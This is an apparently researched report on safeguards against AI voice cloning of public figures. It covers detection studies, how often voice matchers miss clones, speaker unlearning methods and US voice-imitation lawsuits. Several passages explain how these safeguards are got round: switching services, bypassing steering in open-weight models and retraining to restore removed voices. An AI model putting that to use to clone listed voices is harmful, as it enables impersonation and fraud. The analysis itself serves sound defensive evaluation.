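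Listeners might recognise the voice but notice that it is artificial. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to judge whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and they identified 61% of the clones correctly. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) also found that people performed better than chance. However, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) found that listeners were biased towards calling clones human. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed listeners' brain responses but didn't improve their judgements. Most people answering a phone aren't listening for fakes, as participants in such studies are.

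### How often a matcher misses clones

Kato tested two voice matchers against a list of about 1,100 Japanese voice actors. One matcher was trained mostly on English speech and the other on Japanese voice actors. Kato cloned the voices of 120 actors on the list with two publicly available programs, Seed-VC and Irodori-TTS, and set the match threshold at the equal error rate for real recordings.

| What the matcher had to judge | English-trained matcher | Japanese-trained matcher |
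|---|---|---|
| Seed-VC clones of listed actors: missed | 32% | 18% |
| Irodori-TTS clones of listed actors: missed | 49% | 33% |
| Real recordings of unlisted actors: matched to someone on the list | 49% | 18% |

The last row shows why Kato couldn't lower the threshold to catch more clones. The English-trained matcher already wrongly matched about half of the real recordings of unlisted actors to someone on the list. A cloning service with those error rates would turn away about half of its innocent customers and still miss a third or more of the clones.

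In Kato's analysis, the closest clone to any given clone was nearly always another of the same actor, which suggests that the matchers still distinguished between the actors' voices. But synthetic speech as a whole occupied a slightly different region from real speech, which pushed some clones below a threshold set on real recordings. A better matcher could therefore recover some of the missed clones. Kato recommends correcting for this shift, setting a separate threshold for each person, and sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

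These rates probably overstate the problem for a list of politicians, because voice actors perform in many styles and their trained voices are unusually easy to confuse. The results also apply mainly to services that check finished audio. A service that screens uploaded samples, as ElevenLabs does, normally compares one real recording with another. Kato also judged the clones' quality with software instead of listeners, so some of the missed clones may not have fooled anyone.

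### Soundalikes made without a recording

When a user creates a voice from a written description, only a check on the finished audio could catch a resemblance to a listed person. Kato generated 60 voices this way and compared them with the same list of actors. The English-trained matcher linked 17% of the voices to a real actor, and the Japanese-trained one linked 12%.

The two matchers flagged no voices in common. If the generator had been reproducing particular actors from its training data, both should have recognised at least some of them. Kato therefore considers coincidence more likely, but couldn't rule out copying because the generator's training data is secret.

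A more accurate matcher might let more soundalikes through. Engineers normally judge a matcher by how well it separates people, including those who sound similar. The better it does this, the more readily it will let through a voice that resembles Scarlett Johansson's but isn't hers. Accuracy at identifying speakers also doesn't guarantee agreement with listeners. Tang and Groh found that a model with a 12% error rate on speaker identity matched listeners' judgements as well as models with error rates below 2%.

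One proposal is to train models on listeners' judgements instead. A service that did so could block more voices that people would mistake for a listed person's, but it would also block more customers who naturally sound like someone on the list.

The dispute over OpenAI's "Sky" voice was partly about intent, which no matcher can measure. Zampano (2026), in *Italy's Meloni follows pop stars in seeking to trademark her voice*, reports that Johansson had declined to join the project and found the voice "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI denied intentionally imitating her and later withdrew the voice.

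### Other languages

A better matcher would probably help most with language. In Kato's experiment, the Japanese-trained matcher missed fewer clones and made fewer false matches than the English-trained one. The gap in missed clones was much wider at a stricter threshold, where about 1% of comparisons between different real speakers gave a false match. There, the English-trained matcher caught 14% of the Seed-VC clones and the Japanese-trained one caught 57%.

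The English-trained matcher was also much less accurate for women than for men. When Kato used it to identify the actor in real clips, it chose the wrong person for 24.5% of clips of women and 6.3% of clips of men. The Japanese-trained matcher's error rate was between 2% and 3% for both.

Kato can't say how much of this improvement came from the language, because the better matcher had also been trained on actors' speech. At least 21% of the actors in the study were in its training data, although it kept its advantage on the others. A company that adds Japanese politicians to its list still has good reason to test its matcher on Japanese speech first.

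The May 2024 test can't show whether ElevenLabs' matcher had a language problem, because the service probably had no entries for the three EU politicians. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-source cloning models and found that they generally handled changes of language poorly. Speakers of some languages may therefore be harder to imitate for now, but that is weak protection while the models keep improving.

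### Services without a list and models without a service

A user blocked by one company can try another. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish voice-cloning system whose developers acknowledge that they have no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent. For an instant clone, the only evidence of consent is the user's statement. The developers take other precautions, including a live check for more elaborate clones, but don't mention a no-generate list.

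Callum Hood, head of research at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argued that a few vulnerable tools make all the others more vulnerable (reported in Huo, 2024, *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards*). Closing this gap would take a common standard, voluntary or imposed by law, rather than a better matcher at one company. In its report on the test, the Center called for binding industry-wide standards, arguing that companies otherwise have an incentive to release riskier products.

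Even a binding standard for online services wouldn't apply to people who run cloning software on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without a company seeing the recordings they use or the audio they make. When Jin and colleagues gave the 18 open-source models scripts from real robocalls, the models still produced the speech, though with somewhat more mistakes in the wording than with ordinary sentences.

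A developer could include a no-generate list with an open-weight model, but the people most likely to misuse the model would have no reason to keep the list. The developer could instead try to remove particular voices from the model before release.

### Does a list raise the cost of misuse?

ElevenLabs describes its safeguards as overlapping layers, so that if someone evades one, such as the list, others remain. After the 2024 test, Aleksandra Pedraszewska, its head of AI safety, acknowledged that more work remained and urged other platforms to introduce similar measures, Newsday reported. The other five companies didn't respond to requests for comment.

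The best argument for an imperfect list is that it discourages casual misuse. Someone who wants to make a fake clip of a president as a joke may give up after seeing an error message, even if a committed fraudster would look for another tool.

In 2024, finding another tool took very little effort. According to Barrington and colleagues, the magician who made the New Hampshire audio received $150, and ElevenLabs offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. If the list had existed and blocked him, he could have switched to another service in a few minutes. PlayHT and Speechify produced every clip the researchers requested that May, and all six services in the test let users make a short clip for free, according to Global News.

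Small obstacles can still discourage less determined people, but there is little public evidence of how many give up. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning about such scams before the US midterm elections. The warning confirms that criminals still clone candidates' voices, but it can't show how many others a list deterred.

ElevenLabs could publish how many users it blocks and how many of them try again, but it couldn't tell from its records who switched to another service. For a stronger test, researchers could count fake clips of politicians before and after the company lists them, and compare the change with the change for similar politicians who weren't listed. They would also need to trace which software made each clip, as Pindrop did for the New Hampshire call. If clips made with ElevenLabs became rarer but the total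 stayed the same, the list would only have moved the misuse to other tools.

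## Can a model be made unable to copy a listed voice?

Speaker unlearning is the attempt to make a model itself unable to copy a particular person's voice. Kim and colleagues published the first unlearning method for zero-shot voice cloning in 2025, and other groups have since tested it, extended it or proposed alternatives.

### Why deleting recordings doesn't help

The obvious way to try to stop a model from copying someone's voice is to retrain it without their recordings. Kim and colleagues did this with VoiceBox, a zero-shot model that they had trained on 50,000 hours of audiobook readings by about 7,000 people. They chose ten of the readers at random and trained a new model without them. Clones of the ten readers' voices had an average similarity to the sample of 0.708 with the original model and 0.687 with the new one.

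The new model could still copy the ten speakers because zero-shot cloning is a general skill, and removing ten speakers out of thousands barely affects it. The original model scored 0.649 even for people who were not in its training data. A company could truthfully tell a politician that it had never trained on their speeches, and its model would still be able to clone their voice.

Penalising the model for copying a listed voice didn't work either. Kim and colleagues tried two such methods. The first lowered the score for the ten listed voices only to 0.402, and lowered everyone else's to 0.437. The second lowered the score for the ten to 0.179, but speech recognition software then got 47% of the words wrong, probably because the model had learned to produce noise.

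### Training the model to use a different voice

Kim and colleagues' own method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning, gives the model another voice as a training target. It uses two copies of the trained model, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that the developer trains further.

1. The developer takes a recording of a listed person, with its transcript.
2. The teacher receives only the transcript. Without a sample to imitate, it reads the text in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from, so the voice varies from one run to the next.
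3. The student receives the transcript and the listed person's sample. Training pushes its output towards the teacher's random voice.
4. For everyone else, the student trains as before, to reproduce the voice in the sample.

The training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = 0.2 × error on other speakers + 0.8 × error on listed speakers

The weights are higher for the listed speakers, who supply only about a fifth of the training samples. The random voice matters because a user could undo a predictable change. If the student always raised the pitch, for example, the user could lower it again.

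After this training, the average score for the ten listed speakers fell from 0.708 to 0.169, a level at which the student's output resembled the listed person about as little as a stranger's voice might. For other speakers, the score fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. Listeners also rated the listed speakers' clones as less similar, at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44, and found the sound quality somewhat worse. The process took 145,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model.

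### People who sound like a listed speaker

The student has to recognise a listed person's voice to treat it differently, so it might also treat similar voices as if they were listed. To check this, Kim and colleagues selected clips of unlisted people that scored above 0.40 against a clip of one of the ten listed people. Clones made from these clips averaged 0.637 before unlearning and 0.622 after.

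The drop of 0.015 is no larger than the drop for unlisted speakers in general. The average could include a few much larger drops, but probably not many. If the student had mistaken a clip for a listed person's, that clip's score would have fallen to about 0.17. If the other scores stayed the same, an average drop of 0.015 would allow for about 3% of the clips to be mistaken this way.

A filter with a threshold of 0.40 would have blocked all these clips. The student may have done better because it learned each listed voice from many minutes of speech, while the score compares only two short clips.

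However, the test doesn't fully address Kim and colleagues' warning about people who sound alike. A voice that scores just above 0.40 is well below the 0.66 average for two recordings of the same person, but a sibling or skilled impressionist could score much higher. Some genuine recordings of the listed person would score lower than theirs, and the student model would have to avoid copying the voice in those recordings while still being able to copy the sibling's.

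### Steering the model during generation

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes TruS, a method that changes a model's internal activations instead of retraining its weights. Activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next while the model generates speech. Lee, Shin and Lee built TruS on F5-TTS, an openly available cloning model.

TruS first needs a reference point. The developer runs the model on samples from 30 unlisted people and averages their activations, separately for each layer and each step of the generation. When a user submits a listed person's sample, TruS subtracts this average from the activations that the sample produces. The difference shows how the listed person departs from an average speaker. TruS scales it to length 1 and calls the result the steering vector, *s*. It then changes the activations *x* as follows:

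*x*′ = *x* − *α* (*x* · *s*) *s*

TruS measures how far the activations point in the direction that marks the listed person, multiplies that amount by a strength *α*, and subtracts the result along the same direction. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with an average of (3, 0) and values of (3, 4) for the listed person. The steering vector would be (0, 1), and the amount in that direction would be 4. Lee and colleagues set *α* to 1.2, so TruS would subtract 4.8 from the second number and leave (3, −0.8), which is much closer to the average. The first number, which might encode the words or the emotion, would stay the same.

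TruS skips the layers where the listed person is already most similar to the average, because changing them adds little protection and can garble words. When Lee and colleagues steered every layer, the score for listed speakers in the training data fell slightly further, from 0.477 to 0.462, but the word error rate rose from 3.25% to 3.71%.

With their preferred settings, the average score fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers in the model's training data, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten new speakers. In a separate test on acted speech, emotion was almost fully preserved. The word error rate for the new speakers rose from about 2% to 3.3%.

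A fall to 0.48 is probably not enough. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) scored 200 pairs of real clips. Outliers aside, pairs from different speakers scored up to 0.32, and pairs from the same speaker scored 0.46 or more. On that scale, the average steered clone would still pass for the listed person. The comparison is only approximate, because Lee and colleagues used a different embedding model, apparently of the ECAPA-TDNN design. But the two thresholds other researchers set for models of that design, 0.25 and about 0.46, would also class the average steered clone as the same speaker. Lee and colleagues report no listening test of whether people would be less easily fooled.

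### Where the studies disagree

Lee and colleagues also ran Teacher-Guided Unlearning on F5-TTS, using its developers' published code, and got much weaker results. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, listed speakers still scored 0.510, and the score for other speakers had dropped from 0.678 to 0.549. On VoiceBox, Kim and colleagues had reported 0.169 for listed speakers and 0.631 for others.

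Lee and colleagues may have tuned Teacher-Guided Unlearning less carefully than their own method, since they were comparing the two. But a third group, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), also found it less effective on another model, StyleTTS2. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, they retrained only the part of the model that produces the speaker's style. Their embedding model gives high similarity scores even to different people's voices. When they replaced a listed person's sample with a stranger's, the result still scored about 0.63 against the listed person. Teacher-Guided Unlearning lowered the score for a single speaker from the training data from 0.88 to 0.77, less than half of the drop to 0.63. The method's strong results therefore come from VoiceBox, and a company with a different model can't assume that it would get them.

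The groups also disagree about whether these methods work for people outside the training data. Lee and colleagues write that earlier methods cannot handle them. Kim and colleagues had already tested such speakers, and the score fell from 0.678 to 0.186. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found new speakers easier to suppress than those in the training data. With one new speaker, Teacher-Guided Unlearning lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.64, close to a stranger's level.

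The claim is therefore wrong as it stands, though TruS does make it easier to add a person to the list. It needs one recording and no training, while Teacher-Guided Unlearning needs a new training run. The results for new speakers also show that "unlearning" is a misleading name. The model had no recordings of these people to forget, and training taught it to recognise them and respond with another voice.

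### Longer lists

Neither of the two original studies used more than ten listed speakers in an experiment. Kim and colleagues compared lists of one, three and ten people and found almost no difference, with average scores of 0.164, 0.159 and 0.169. ElevenLabs' list has hundreds of names, so the test by Lertpetchpun and colleagues, which went up to 100 people, is more relevant.

They measured how well each method separated listed from unlisted speakers. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen clone of an unlisted speaker is closer to its sample than a randomly chosen clone of a listed one. It is 100% if the method always suppresses listed voices more than others, and 50% if it treats them the same. They also tried a perfect filter, which was given correct labels for who was listed and replaced those speakers' samples with other people's.

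| People on the list | Score for listed speakers after unlearning | Score for other speakers after unlearning | Separation after unlearning | Separation with a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 71% | 90% |
| 15 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 66% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 53% | 91% |

With 100 people on the list, the model copied listed speakers almost as well as unlisted ones. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also developed a stronger method that penalises any output resembling a listed speaker. It reached 95% with one listed speaker but only 64% with 100, and it made the speech harder to understand. They suggest that listed voices get closer together as the list grows, so pushing the output away from one moves it towards another. The study used no human listeners and tested only one model. The method might work better with 100 names on another model, but nobody seems to have shown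 this.

The perfect filter worked equally well at every list length because it never had to recognise anybody. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues replaced it with a real filter, which compared embeddings using the default threshold of 0.86, separation was only about 50%, even with one person on the list. Scores for unlisted speakers fell from 0.87 to 0.63, as low as for a random replacement, which suggests that the filter replaced nearly everyone's sample. A threshold suited to the task might have done much better, but the result shows that a real filter can perform far worse than a perfect one.

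TruS has the same gap. Lee and colleagues steered the model only when they knew that a sample came from a listed person, and they assumed that the output for everyone else would stay unchanged. A real service would first need a voice matcher to identify listed people, and false matches become more common as the list grows.

Once the matcher has identified a listed person, the service can refuse the request, so no clone is made. TruS still produces a clone that scores about 0.48. Steering could be more useful for doubtful matches, where a refusal might wrongly block an innocent customer. With steering, that customer would get a voice less like their own instead of an error message, and might not know why.

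### Requests that arrive one at a time

Kim and colleagues removed their ten voices together, but a real list changes with every election. Kim, Kang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original method, tested removal requests that arrive one after another. After the first request, Teacher-Guided Unlearning lowered the first speaker's score from 0.721 to 0.164. After the second request, for a different speaker, the first speaker's score rose back to 0.612. After the third, the second speaker's score had also risen back, to 0.546.

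The model becomes able to copy the earlier speakers again because each round also trains it to keep copying unlisted people. That training strengthens its general ability to copy voices, and the later rounds don't teach it to treat the earlier speakers as exceptions.

A company could avoid this by training against the whole list each time. By the third request, that training took 87.5 hours on the researchers' hardware, compared with 29 for the newest speaker alone, and the time grows with every name. The company would also have to keep recordings of people who may have asked it to delete their data. This is a serious obstacle for private individuals, but less so for politicians, whose speeches are public.

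Kim, Kang and colleagues propose CORTIS, a method that doesn't need the old recordings. In each round, it changes only the 30% of the model's weights that matter most for the new speaker and least for earlier removals and other voices. It also uses the same kind of subtraction as TruS, but on the weight changes, removing any part that points in a direction earlier removals used. Handling the third request took only 3.5 hours.

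After five requests, all five speakers scored below 0.20, but the average score for unlisted people fell from 0.649 to 0.527. The researchers treat anything below 0.46 as a failure, so five requests brought the average about two-thirds of the way to failure. Most of the drop came in the first two rounds, so it may not continue at that pace. Still, five requests are too few to show that the method could handle a list of hundreds.

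### Models with public weights

Teacher-Guided Unlearning and CORTIS could help most on a user's own computer, where a filter is useless. They change the model's weights, so the protection remains when someone downloads the model. TruS is instead an extra step in the software that runs the model, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can bypass such methods.

However, a user can also retrain a downloaded model. Kim and colleagues tried to restore the ten voices by training the altered model further. This worked when they had plenty of audio from each speaker, although the model lost much of its ability to copy anyone else. It failed when they had only about a minute of audio per speaker. They argue that an attacker with plenty of audio could get similar results from an ordinary text-to-speech model anyway.

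That is some comfort for a private person whose voice appears in a few short clips, but much less for a president or film star with hours of recordings online. The experiment also tried only one way of recovering the voices, so a more skilled attacker might still succeed. Kim, Kang and colleagues did not test CORTIS against deliberate recovery. Researchers have studied the problem for faces in image generation, where *ROVER* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods can weaken or fail under attack. The paper proposes a defence, but it has not been shown to work for voices.

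A developer also has to remove the voices before publishing the weights. It can train a new version when someone joins the list, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who enters politics after the release will remain unprotected in those copies.

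## Whose voice have courts protected from imitation?

Companies choose whose voices to block, but someone who is on no company's list can still sue over an imitation. In the United States, the main basis for such a lawsuit is the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. It is state law, so the protection varies by state. Some states recognize the right by statute and others through common law, which judges develop in their decisions, while California does both.

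Federal copyright and trademark law also come up in these cases. Copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it, so a new recording that imitates an old one doesn't infringe, however close the imitation. Trademark law protects signs that buyers use to identify who made or endorsed a product, and a voice can sometimes be such a sign.

### Bette Midler and the backup singer

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made 19 television commercials for Ford's Lincoln Mercury cars, set to popular songs of the 1970s. The agency tried to hire the original singers and used soundalikes for the ten it couldn't get, Judge John Noonan wrote in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Bette Midler's manager declined as soon as he heard that the job was a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, played her Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance"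 and told her to sound as much like it as she could. Many of Hedwig's friends thought the singer in the commercial was Midler.

The agency had a licence for the song, so Midler had no copyright claim. California's publicity statute didn't help her either. It covers the use of a person's "voice", but Noonan reasoned that the commercial used Hedwig's voice, not Midler's. The trial court had ruled against Midler, although it compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief".

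The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the case under California's common law. Judge Noonan reasoned that the agency would hardly have asked Midler to sing, or told Hedwig to imitate her, if Midler's voice had no value to it. He concluded that the agency had taken part of Midler's identity, and that this was worth what the market would have paid her to sing the commercial herself.

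Noonan said the court did not need to hold that every imitation of a voice in advertising is unlawful. He limited the ruling to cases that meet several conditions, each of which leaves some people out:

| Condition | How Midler met it | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The person is a professional singer | She had won a Grammy and made platinum records | Actors, broadcasters, politicians and anyone else known for speaking |
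| The voice is distinctive | Listeners identified her from the sound alone | People who sound like many others |
| The voice is widely known | She had a national audience | Private individuals, and performers whom few people could name |
| The imitation is deliberate | The agency told Hedwig to copy the record | Anyone whom a voice resembles by accident |
| The imitation serves to sell a product | It advertised cars | Victims of hoaxes, harassment and election robocalls |

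The New Hampshire robocall deliberately imitated a widely known voice, but it would fail two of these conditions because Biden isn't a singer and the call sold nothing. A claim by a grandson whose voice a swindler cloned would fail at least the first and third. Either of them could still win in court, because Noonan decided only the case in front of him, but their lawyers would have to persuade a judge to extend the rule.

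Midler asked for $2.5 million from the agency and $10 million from Ford. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that a jury awarded her $400,000 in October 1989 and that the courts ruled out punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish a defendant.

### Tom Waits and the Doritos commercial

Less than three months after the Midler ruling, about 250 radio stations began to play a commercial for SalsaRio Doritos in what sounded like Tom Waits's gravelly voice. Waits had for years publicly refused to do commercials. The facts in the Ninth Circuit's *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992) leave little doubt that the imitation was deliberate. Frito-Lay's agency, Tracy-Locke, took inspiration from Waits's song "Step Right Up", a parody of advertising. It rejected a respected blues singer and chose Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting his Waits impression.

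The agency also knew the risk. Its musical director told Carter that he might lose the job because he sounded too much like Waits. Its executive producer tried to get him to tone down the impression, then recorded a backup version with another singer. On the day of release, a lawyer warned that recent case law made a lawsuit a real possibility, though he thought Waits would lose because nobody owns a musical style. Frito-Lay heard both versions and picked Carter's.

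The jury awarded Waits about $2.6 million, mostly as punishment. Tom Waits Library's *Copyright*, a fan site's account of the case, breaks down the sum:

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market value of Waits's services | $100,000 |
| Injury to his peace, happiness and feelings | $200,000 |
| Injury to his goodwill and professional standing | $75,000 |
| Punitive damages | $2,000,000 |
| Damages under federal trademark law | $100,000 |
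| Lawyers' fees | $125,000 |

The Ninth Circuit struck out the $100,000 in trademark damages because it duplicated other parts of the award, and upheld the rest. The award for hurt feelings was twice the market value of the performance. Waits testified that the commercial embarrassed him and that he spent days phoning friends to tell them he hadn't made it. In Midler's case, Noonan had described the harm as the loss of something she could have sold. Waits would never have sold his voice for a commercial, and much of his injury came from appearing to have done so.

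The case also made two of Midler's conditions easier to meet. A voice counted as distinctive if listeners could identify it with a particular singer, even if it didn't sound unusual. A singer could count as widely known without being a superstar. The court refused to exclude singers whom only their own fans would recognise, as the defendants wanted, because damages could reflect how famous a singer was.

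Waits also won a false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Such a claim requires that an imitation be likely to make consumers think the person sponsors or approves of a product. The defendants argued that Waits couldn't sue under the act because he didn't compete with a snack company. The court disagreed, which gave celebrities with recognisable voices a federal claim in addition to the one under California law.

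### Two voice actors and their clones

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage were little-known voice actors in New York. Lovo, a company that sells synthetic narration, hired them through the freelance marketplace Fiverr without identifying itself. It paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings it said were for internal, academic research, and Sage $400 for what it called test scripts for radio ads. In 2023 they heard a podcast narrator who sounded like Lehrman, and they discovered that Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman".

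These are the actors' allegations. Judge J. Paul Oetken's opinion in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025) took them as true in order to decide which claims could go forward:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York's privacy statute | Survived | It covers commercial use of a living person's voice without written consent |
| Breach of contract | Survived | Lovo's messages had promised limited use of the recordings |
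| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo told customers that they were getting full commercial rights |
| Copyright, for playing Sage's own recording to investors | Survived | Lovo used the actual recording |
| Copyright, for training the model | Failed, but the actors could amend it | The complaint didn't explain what training involves |
| Copyright, for the cloned speech | Failed | Imitating the sounds in a recording isn't copying it |
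| Trademark law, for false association | Failed | The voices were the service that the actors sold, not a sign of who provided it |
| Trademark law, for false advertising | Failed | Lovo had marketed the voices as clones |
| Fraud and other common-law claims | Failed | They mostly duplicated the contract claim or fell under the privacy statute |

Oetken rejected Lovo's argument that the actors couldn't use trademark law because they weren't celebrities. He compared them with the famous baseball player Babe Ruth, whose daughters had lost a lawsuit over photographs of him in a calendar. The photographs showed buyers what was in the calendar, not who had made or approved it. Similarly, a client who pays Lehrman to narrate a script is buying the sound of his voice. The voice in the Doritos commercial suggested to listeners that Waits endorsed the product, but nobody who heard "Kyle Snow" would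 conclude that Lehrman endorsed anything.

Oetken also worried about what would follow if the actors won on this point. Trademark law doesn't require intent to copy, so under the actors' theory Sage could sue a newcomer to the profession for using her own voice if it happened to sound like Sage's.

Under New York's privacy statute, the actors instead had to show that Lovo used their voices in New York, for advertising or trade, without written consent. They did not have to be famous. The statute, as reproduced in Beebe (2014), *Trademark Law*, lets "any person" sue if someone uses their name, portrait, picture or voice in this way. Oetken explained that the statute's purpose is to protect identity, so the person has to be recognisable. At this stage, statements from people in the industry who recognised the clones were enough, and Lovo had weakened its position by advertising its clones as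 "practically indistinguishable" from the real voice.

Lovo's main objection was that New York had amended its law in response to digital replicas of dead performers, which implied that the law didn't cover replicas of the living. Oetken replied that the state's highest court had already accepted that a computer-generated figure could be a "portrait" of a living person, so the legislature had no need to add replicas of the living. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. His reading is broader than Noonan's reading of the California statute, although the facts also differ. Noonan's case involved a second singer using her own voice, whereas Lovo had allegedly made its clones from the actors' recordings.

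The New York statute still leaves out many victims. It covers only advertising and trade, so it doesn't apply to a classmate who clones a girl's voice to humiliate her, and it exempts newsworthy uses. Victims must sue within one year of first publication, though Oetken thought that each new clip from a clone might restart that period. Under his reasoning, Lovo's customers could also be liable for using the voices, even if they believed their subscriptions allowed it.

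The ruling didn't establish that Lovo had broken the law, because the actors still had to prove the surviving claims. Oetken also gave them 14 days to decide whether to amend their claim about training. The decision came from a single trial judge, so other courts can find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### Sky: a soundalike with her own voice

Every defendant so far had either told someone to imitate a performer or, allegedly, copied the performer's recordings. The dispute over OpenAI's "Sky" is harder because OpenAI may have done neither. Sky became available as a ChatGPT voice in September 2023. Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI system in the film *Her*, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked her that month to voice ChatGPT and that she declined. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new version with Sky's voice, and Altman posted "her". Johansson said that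 he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew the voice after her lawyers wrote to the company, so no court ruled on the dispute.

OpenAI said that Sky's voice came from a different actress using her natural speaking voice. The Washington Post reported that month that OpenAI had hired her months before Altman approached Johansson, that the casting call hadn't asked for a Johansson soundalike, and that the actress's audition recordings sounded identical to Sky. The actress said through her agent that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her.

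If Johansson had sued under Midler's rule, she would have had little trouble proving that her voice was widely known or that OpenAI was using Sky to sell a product. A judge would have had to extend the rule from singers to actors, which seems a small step. Proving that OpenAI had deliberately imitated her would have been much harder. Young & Rubicam told Hedwig to imitate Midler after Midler had turned the agency down, whereas OpenAI had apparently hired its actress before approaching Johansson. Altman's approaches and his post suggest that he valued the resemblance, but they don't show that anyone created it on purpose.

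A company could also listen to hundreds of auditions and choose the actress who sounds most like a star, without telling her to imitate anyone, a possibility Noonan had no reason to consider. If that counts as deliberate imitation, the star is better protected, but the actress could lose work because of her natural voice. If it doesn't, companies have an easy way around Midler. The reports about OpenAI's casting make this explanation less likely for Sky, but they can't rule out that someone preferred the actress because she sounded like a star.

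Voice matching wouldn't have settled whether Sky imitated Johansson. NPR asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Their software found Johansson's voice more similar to Sky than 98% of the others, but it often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as even closer. A high rank among 600 voices could result from imitation or from an actress having a fairly common type of voice.

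### David Greene against Google

David Greene, a former host of National Public Radio's *Morning Edition*, has a pending suit against Google, which he filed in a California state court on 23 January 2026. In his complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), he alleges that Google used his voice without permission to develop NotebookLM, a product that turns documents into podcasts with artificial hosts. He says the default male voice has his sound, cadence and mannerisms. Android Authority's *NotebookLM under fire* (2026) reports that Google called the suit "baseless". Google says the voice came from a paid professional actor.

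Google moved the case to federal court and argued that federal copyright law displaced Greene's state claims because they were really about copied recordings. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Greene v. Google LLC* on 23 July 2026. He found that the claims concern what NotebookLM's voice sounds like, rather than how Google trained it. Google also argued that Midler didn't apply because a human had done the imitation in that case. Breyer answered that Midler's rule covers voice imitation in general, including imitation by AI.

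Breyer sent the case back to the state court without deciding whether the voice resembles Greene's, whether Google had copied it, or whether Google's other grounds for dismissal were valid. His ruling makes it harder for an AI company to defeat a publicity claim by relabelling it as a copyright claim, but Greene still has to prove his claim.

The return to state court matters because California's own courts don't have to follow Midler and Waits, which were federal rulings on California law. McPherson LLP's *Voice Misappropriation in California* describes a 2001 decision in which a state court read the law the same way, but adds that nobody can cite it as precedent. Greene's claim under the California statute could also depend on whether the state court follows Noonan, who thought an imitator's voice was not the plaintiff's, or accepts reasoning like Oetken's about clones.

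According to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*, the lawsuit cites an automated forensic analysis that gave 53–60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on Greene's recordings. If that figure is a probability, it is only a little better than even. The analysis is also about training, whereas Breyer understood Greene's claims to be about the resulting voice. Greene could win without proving that Google had used his recordings if he showed that it had deliberately made the voice sound like his. If Google picked an actor who happens to sound like Greene, his case has the same weakness as Johansson's would have had.

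### How a court and a matcher can disagree

Courts in these cases consider how well known the person is, what the defendant intended, how the defendant used the voice, and whether listeners were confused. A voice matcher measures only how similar two recordings are.

Suppose that a service has Waits on a list of 500 people and blocks any upload that scores 0.55 or more, the threshold that kept wrongful blocks to about 1% in the earlier calculation. It receives two uploads, with invented scores:

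- A retired bus driver with a naturally raspy voice uploads a recording of himself, because he wants to make audiobooks for his grandchildren. He has never heard of Waits. His voice scores 0.58.
- An advertising agency uploads a recording of an impersonator who has practised Waits's growl and phrasing. The agency wants him for a crisps commercial, and most fans would think that Waits had made it. His voice scores 0.48, because the matcher gives little weight to phrasing.

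The service blocks the bus driver's upload and accepts the agency's. A court applying Midler and Waits would reach the opposite result in both cases, because the driver has imitated nobody and has nothing to sell, while the agency has done almost exactly what Tracy-Locke did in 1988. No threshold gets both right, because the driver's voice scores higher than the one the agency uploaded. At 0.45 the service would block both uploads, and at 0.60 it would accept both.

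A consent check would help the driver if the service let it override the list, since he can show that he is the speaker. But an impersonator can show that too. Hedwig, Carter and the actress behind Sky all agreed to make their recordings. A consent check establishes only that the speaker agreed, and Midler's complaint was that a willing speaker had imitated her without her consent.

Courts can weigh evidence that is unavailable to a matcher, such as the agency's instructions to Hedwig or the warnings that Tracy-Locke ignored. They also take far longer. Waits sued in November 1988, won his verdict in 1990 and waited until 1992 for the appeal ruling. A company using a no-generate list has to decide at once, so if it wants to follow the law more closely, it can at best treat a high score as a reason to ask the customer questions.

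### Should protection depend on fame?

A fame requirement makes sense if the wrong is taking commercial value without paying for it. Advertisers imitate Midler because audiences already like her, and she built that appeal through years of work. An unknown person's voice may be pleasant, but it has no existing audience. On this view, an advertiser who hires someone with a similar voice has taken nothing from the unknown person.

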